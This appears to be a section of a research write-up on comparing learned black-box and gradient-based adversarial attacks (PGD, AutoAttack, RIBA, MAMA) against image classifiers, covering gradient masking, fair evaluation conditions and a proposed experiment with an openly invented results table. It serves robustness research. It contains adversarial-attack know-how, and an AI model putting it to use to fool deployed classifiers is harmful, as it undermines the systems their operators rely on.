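Unlike trained policies and per-image searches, PGD needs white-box access. One backward pass gives it 3,072 partial derivatives for a CIFAR-10 image, whereas one query gives a black-box attacker at most ten class scores. A thousand PGD steps therefore provide far more information than a thousand queries, so comparing step and query counts doesn't show which method is more efficient.

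If a policy without gradient access fools the victim classifier on as many images as PGD does within the same perturbation budget, keeping the parameters secret gives little protection against an attacker with enough queries. If the policy succeeds on far fewer images, many images have adversarial perturbations that it can't find.

Black-box results alone can't show whether an attack is weak or the victim model is robust. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B/16, RL Max Loss fooled the model on 28% of images and Square Attack on 31%. Domico and colleagues name PGD as a white-box method for the same goal, but their comparison includes no gradient attack. If PGD would succeed on 35% of these images within the L2 budget of 0.3, both black-box attacks are close to what is achievable, but if it would succeed on 95%, both miss most of the vulnerable images.

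### How PGD can fail

Bakos and colleagues describe PGD as one of the strongest first-order attacks, which use only gradients. Fooling the victim with PGD proves that an image is vulnerable, but a better attack might still succeed where PGD fails, so PGD's success rate is not an upper bound for other attacks.

The step size can affect how strong a gradient attack is. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (Xiong and Hsieh, 2020) added a line search to PGD. The search starts with a large step and halves it until the loss rises enough. Against an MNIST network defended by adversarial training (training on attacked images), this lowered accuracy under attack from 87.33% to 86.09%.

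The choice of loss can matter much more. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) ran PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts against 12 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. One of them, AT-HE, was 61.72% accurate when PGD used the usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log-probability of the correct label. With a loss based on the margin between the correct class and the best wrong one, accuracy fell to 55.27%. AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, lowered it to 53.74%. A policy could therefore succeed on hundreds of test images where cross-entropy PGD failed, without being an unusually strong attack.

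PGD can also fail because of gradient masking, where the victim's gradient isn't useful for raising the loss although adversarial images exist nearby. For example, multiplying the margin of the three-pixel classifier by 1,000 doesn't change its labels, so an L-infinity budget above 0.057 is still enough to change the label from "cat" to "dog". But the cat's margin is now 200, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to the probability of "dog", which is about $10^{-87}$. This rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so PGD never moves.

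PGD on the margin itself would still succeed, because the signs of that gradient are unchanged. A random search that moves every pixel to the edge of its budget would also succeed. With a budget of 0.1, two of the eight possible combinations flip the label, so the search would need four attempts on average. But a black-box agent that changed one pixel by 0.05 and checked the probability would get no useful feedback, because the victim would still output 100% "cat".

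This is why AutoAttack combines four different methods. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other using a loss that doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by the same number. The third, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't need gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

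Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack, lists several examples:

- One classifier keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output can jump when the image changes slightly. AutoAttack left it with an accuracy of 18.5%, but one run of a PGD variant and 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced this to 7.4%.
- Another includes a block that solves a differential equation. Adding adversarial images made on the classifier it was built from lowered its accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%.
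- For a third, called MeanSparse, a gradient attack that replaced a troublesome operation with a smoother one in the backward pass lowered accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%.

If a policy succeeds where PGD fails, the likely explanations are a weak PGD run or masked gradients. A researcher can check by rerunning PGD with another loss and more restarts, then trying adversarial images made on a substitute classifier. Such images normally work less well than a direct attack, so if they work better, the victim's gradients are probably masked. Xiong and Hsieh ran the substitute test on a CIFAR-10 network they had defended. Its accuracy was 42.89% under 100 steps of PGD and 63.17% on images made on an adversarially trained substitute, so they found no sign of masking.

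### RIBA against PGD

Direct comparisons between reinforcement-learning attacks and PGD seem to be rare. Krone and colleagues compared one such attack, RIBA, with FGSM and PGD on 100 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images that the victim, an adversarially trained WideResNet-82-8, classified correctly. RIBA was limited to 10,000 queries and PGD to 10,000 gradient steps. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, FGSM fooled the network on 13% of the images, and PGD and RIBA each fooled it on 18%. RIBA's successful attacks took a mean of 1,117 queries and a median of 414.

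With only 100 images, these rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 12% to 27% for 18 successes and 8% to 21% for FGSM's 13. If all the attacks used the same images, as seems likely, comparing which images each one fooled would be more informative. PGD and RIBA might have fooled the same 18, or they might have shared only nine and fooled 27 between them, in which case each missed a third of the images known to be vulnerable. Krone and colleagues don't report the overlap.

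Even RIBA's lead over FGSM is uncertain. The evidence for it is strongest if RIBA succeeded on all 13 images where FGSM did, plus five more. But if the two attacks were equally good, all five images on which they differed would still favor the same attack about 6% of the time.

RobustBench provides a stronger reference point. It lists the same victim with an accuracy of 93.11% on unaltered images and 71.59% under AutoAttack. Converted to a success rate on correctly classified images, this is

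$$\frac{93.11 - 71.59}{93.11} \approx 23.1\%$$

AutoAttack should therefore fool the victim on about 23 of 100 such images. This is within RIBA's interval, so RIBA may be nearly as strong as AutoAttack on this victim, although RIBA's count of 18 is only 78% of AutoAttack's expected 23.

The PGD run may also have been weaker than it could have been. The victim model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), in which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used 40 PGD steps on a margin loss as a test that takes less compute than AutoAttack. They note that it tends to leave accuracy about one point higher, which would correspond to about 22 successes in 100. Krone and colleagues allowed 250 times as many steps and got 18. The difference could easily be chance, but they don't state the loss, step size or number of restarts, so poor settings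 could also explain it.

Counting successes against such a robust victim may also overstate how often an attack truly fools it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from a small human study that about 10% of the images AutoAttack produces against their best classifier no longer fit their original labels. That classifier mislabels about 26% of attacked images, so more than a third of its apparent errors might be on images that people would also relabel.

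The result is good evidence that a black-box attack can get close to PGD on a robust classifier. RIBA starts over on every image, so the result can't be used to judge policies that carry experience from one image to the next.

### Learned attackers that receive the gradient

The learned attackers of Xiong and Hsieh and of Yang and colleagues allow a more detailed comparison with PGD, but they receive the victim's gradient at every step. In both, a recurrent network receives the partial derivative with respect to one value in the image and outputs a change to that value. The network applies the same rule to every value but keeps a separate memory for each. The attackers learn by backpropagation through the steps of the attack, without reinforcement learning.

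Xiong and Hsieh's attacker has only 120 parameters. They trained it together with one classifier and then used it to attack others, including three that had learned to resist PGD:

| Victim | Accuracy after 10 PGD steps | After 10 learned steps | After 100 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network, MNIST | 94.89% | 94.39% | 94.28% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 42.32% | 41.07% | 40.75% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 46.64% | 45.41% | 45.13% |

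In each case, the learned attacker achieved in ten steps about four fifths of the improvement that PGD got from 90 more steps. Its advantage in loss was greatest in the first few steps.

The learned attacker's advantage nearly disappears when the gradient attack has plenty of steps and restarts. Yang and colleagues compared their learned attacker, MAMA, with PGD, using ODI to choose varied starting points for both. Each attack had 100 steps and 20 restarts. Across the 12 classifiers, MAMA lowered accuracy by 0.05 to 0.18 percentage points more than PGD did, or 5 to 18 images out of 10,000. MAMA was also slightly stronger than AutoAttack on all 12, and it used about 2,000 forward passes per image, compared with 7,400 for AutoAttack.

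These results suggest that learning and memory mainly make a gradient attack faster. They fit the finding by Mądry and colleagues that PGD runs from different starting points reach similar losses. A black-box policy has more room to improve because it lacks the gradient that makes PGD's simple rule effective.

Yang and colleagues also tested a convolutional network that generates perturbations. On four classifiers, it left accuracy only 0.6 to 0.9 points higher than 20 steps of PGD did. Networks of this kind usually receive only the original image. If this one did too, it had learned during training to produce most of PGD's effect without gradients at attack time, though the training itself would still have needed white-box access.

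### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison between a policy and PGD should hold several things constant:

- **Victim and images.** Both attacks should face the same trained network and the same images, and researchers should report how many images each attack fools alone.
- **Norm and budget.** An L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows an L2 perturbation of up to 1.74, almost six times the budget in Domico and colleagues' main experiments.
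- **Definition of success.** For the WideResNet-82-8, AutoAttack's success rate is 23.1% if only correctly classified images count, but 28.4% if images that the victim already mislabelled count as successes. Researchers should also decide whether an attack succeeds if any intermediate image fools the victim or only if the final one does.
- **Restarts.** An attack with a 10% chance of success on some image has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent runs. A policy that acts randomly should get as many runs as PGD.
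- **Computation.** A PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass, while a query takes only a forward pass. Researchers should count these separately and report the cost of training the policy.

They should also tune both attacks with similar care, including PGD's loss and step size.

### Measuring how close a policy gets

Success rates don't show how close the failed attacks came. A more informative measure divides the total loss increase that the policy achieves by the increase that PGD achieves on the same images:

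$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i \big[\Phi(x_i^{\text{policy}}) - \Phi(x_i)\big]}{\sum_i \big[\Phi(x_i^{\text{PGD}}) - \Phi(x_i)\big]}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cross-entropy loss, $x_i$ is an original image, and the other two images are the attacks' results. One could calculate such a ratio from the losses that Xiong and Hsieh plotted for their attacker and PGD after each step. Their attacker reached higher losses than PGD, so its ratio would be above 1.

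On the three-pixel cat, three moves of 0.05 raised the loss by 0.120, while PGD with a budget of 0.1 raised it by 0.173. The ratio of the first increase to the second is about 0.70, although both attacks changed the label to "dog". Cross-entropy keeps growing after the label flips, so a policy that stops at its first success gets a lower ratio.

One solution is to measure progress only up to the point where the label flips. The cat image starts with a margin of 0.2, and both attacks bring it below zero, so both get full credit and the ratio is 1. An attack that made only the first move would lower the margin to 0.1 and get a ratio of 0.5, compared with 0.27 under cross-entropy.

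Dividing the policy's total loss increase by PGD's is safer than averaging the ratios for each image. Suppose PGD raises the loss by 2 on one image and 0.01 on another, while a policy raises it by 1 and 0.05. The individual ratios are 0.5 and 5, and their average of 2.75 makes the policy look much stronger than PGD. The ratio of the totals is $1.05/2.01 \approx 0.52$.

### An experiment to separate the causes

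A policy may perform worse than PGD because its inputs omit important information, because it learned poorly, or because it lacks a gradient. A researcher could separate these causes by training several policies with the same victim and actions but different inputs. The RL Max Loss setting, with a ResNet-50 victim on CIFAR-10, would suit this experiment.

The comparison should include a version of PGD limited to the same actions as the agent. At each step, it could change the five values with the largest partial derivatives by 0.05 in the directions that raise the loss, and try a smaller change if the environment rejects the first. Running ordinary PGD as well would show how much the restricted actions weaken the attack.

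The table lists six attackers. The ratios are relative to the restricted version of PGD and are invented to show how to interpret the results.

| Attacker | What it receives | Invented ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Full state | Current and original images, label, step count | 0.60 |
| Code only | Codes of both images, label, step count | 0.35 |
| Code plus victim's outputs | The same, plus class scores | 0.50 |
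| Code plus memory | The same as code only, plus a memory of earlier codes, actions and rewards | 0.45 |
| Full state plus gradient | Everything in the full state, plus the victim's gradient | 0.90 |
| PGD | The victim's gradient and a fixed rule | 1.00 |

The code-only policy receives the label, the step count and a code for the original image, so it lacks only the information the encoder discards. The gap between it and the full-state policy, 0.25 here, measures the effect of losing that information. The class scores recover 0.15 of the 0.25 gap, and memory recovers 0.10. A full-state policy with memory would be a useful control, because Tao and colleagues found that recurrent networks often helped for reasons other than recovering hidden information.

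Adding the gradient to the full state raises the ratio by 0.30. Formally, the gradient adds no information, because the current image and label determine it once the victim is fixed. But a policy without the gradient has to learn from rewards how the victim responds to changes in the image, which is much of what backpropagation would have calculated.

The remaining gap of 0.10 between the gradient policy and PGD measures poor learning. The policy has everything it needs to copy PGD's rule, so if it does worse, the cause is its training or its network. It could well do worse, since Yang and colleagues found that their attacker learned faster and became stronger when training penalised it for departing from PGD's step. If a gradient policy did better than PGD, it would have found a better rule than PGD's greedy one.

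Each policy would need several training runs with different random seeds, because the differences between runs could be as large as the gaps being measured. The choice of images adds less uncertainty if there are enough of them. With 5,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for a success rate near 50% is about ±1.4 percentage points.

The encoder could still distort the comparison between the code-only and full-state policies. A pretrained encoder might help the code-only policy learn faster, so that it appears to lose nothing by not seeing the pixels. To prevent this, the full-state policy should receive the codes as well as the pixels. If the encoder is trained along with the policy, a larger encoder may keep more detail, but it also adds trainable parameters. The researcher should therefore freeze one encoder, vary only the length of its code, and keep the number of trainable parameters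 in the policy roughly equal.

A code may also be harder to use than pixels even if it contains the same information. The researcher could test this by scrambling the pixels in the same way for every image and training another full-state policy on the scrambled images. The scrambling is reversible and loses no information, so any drop in performance must come from the form of the input.
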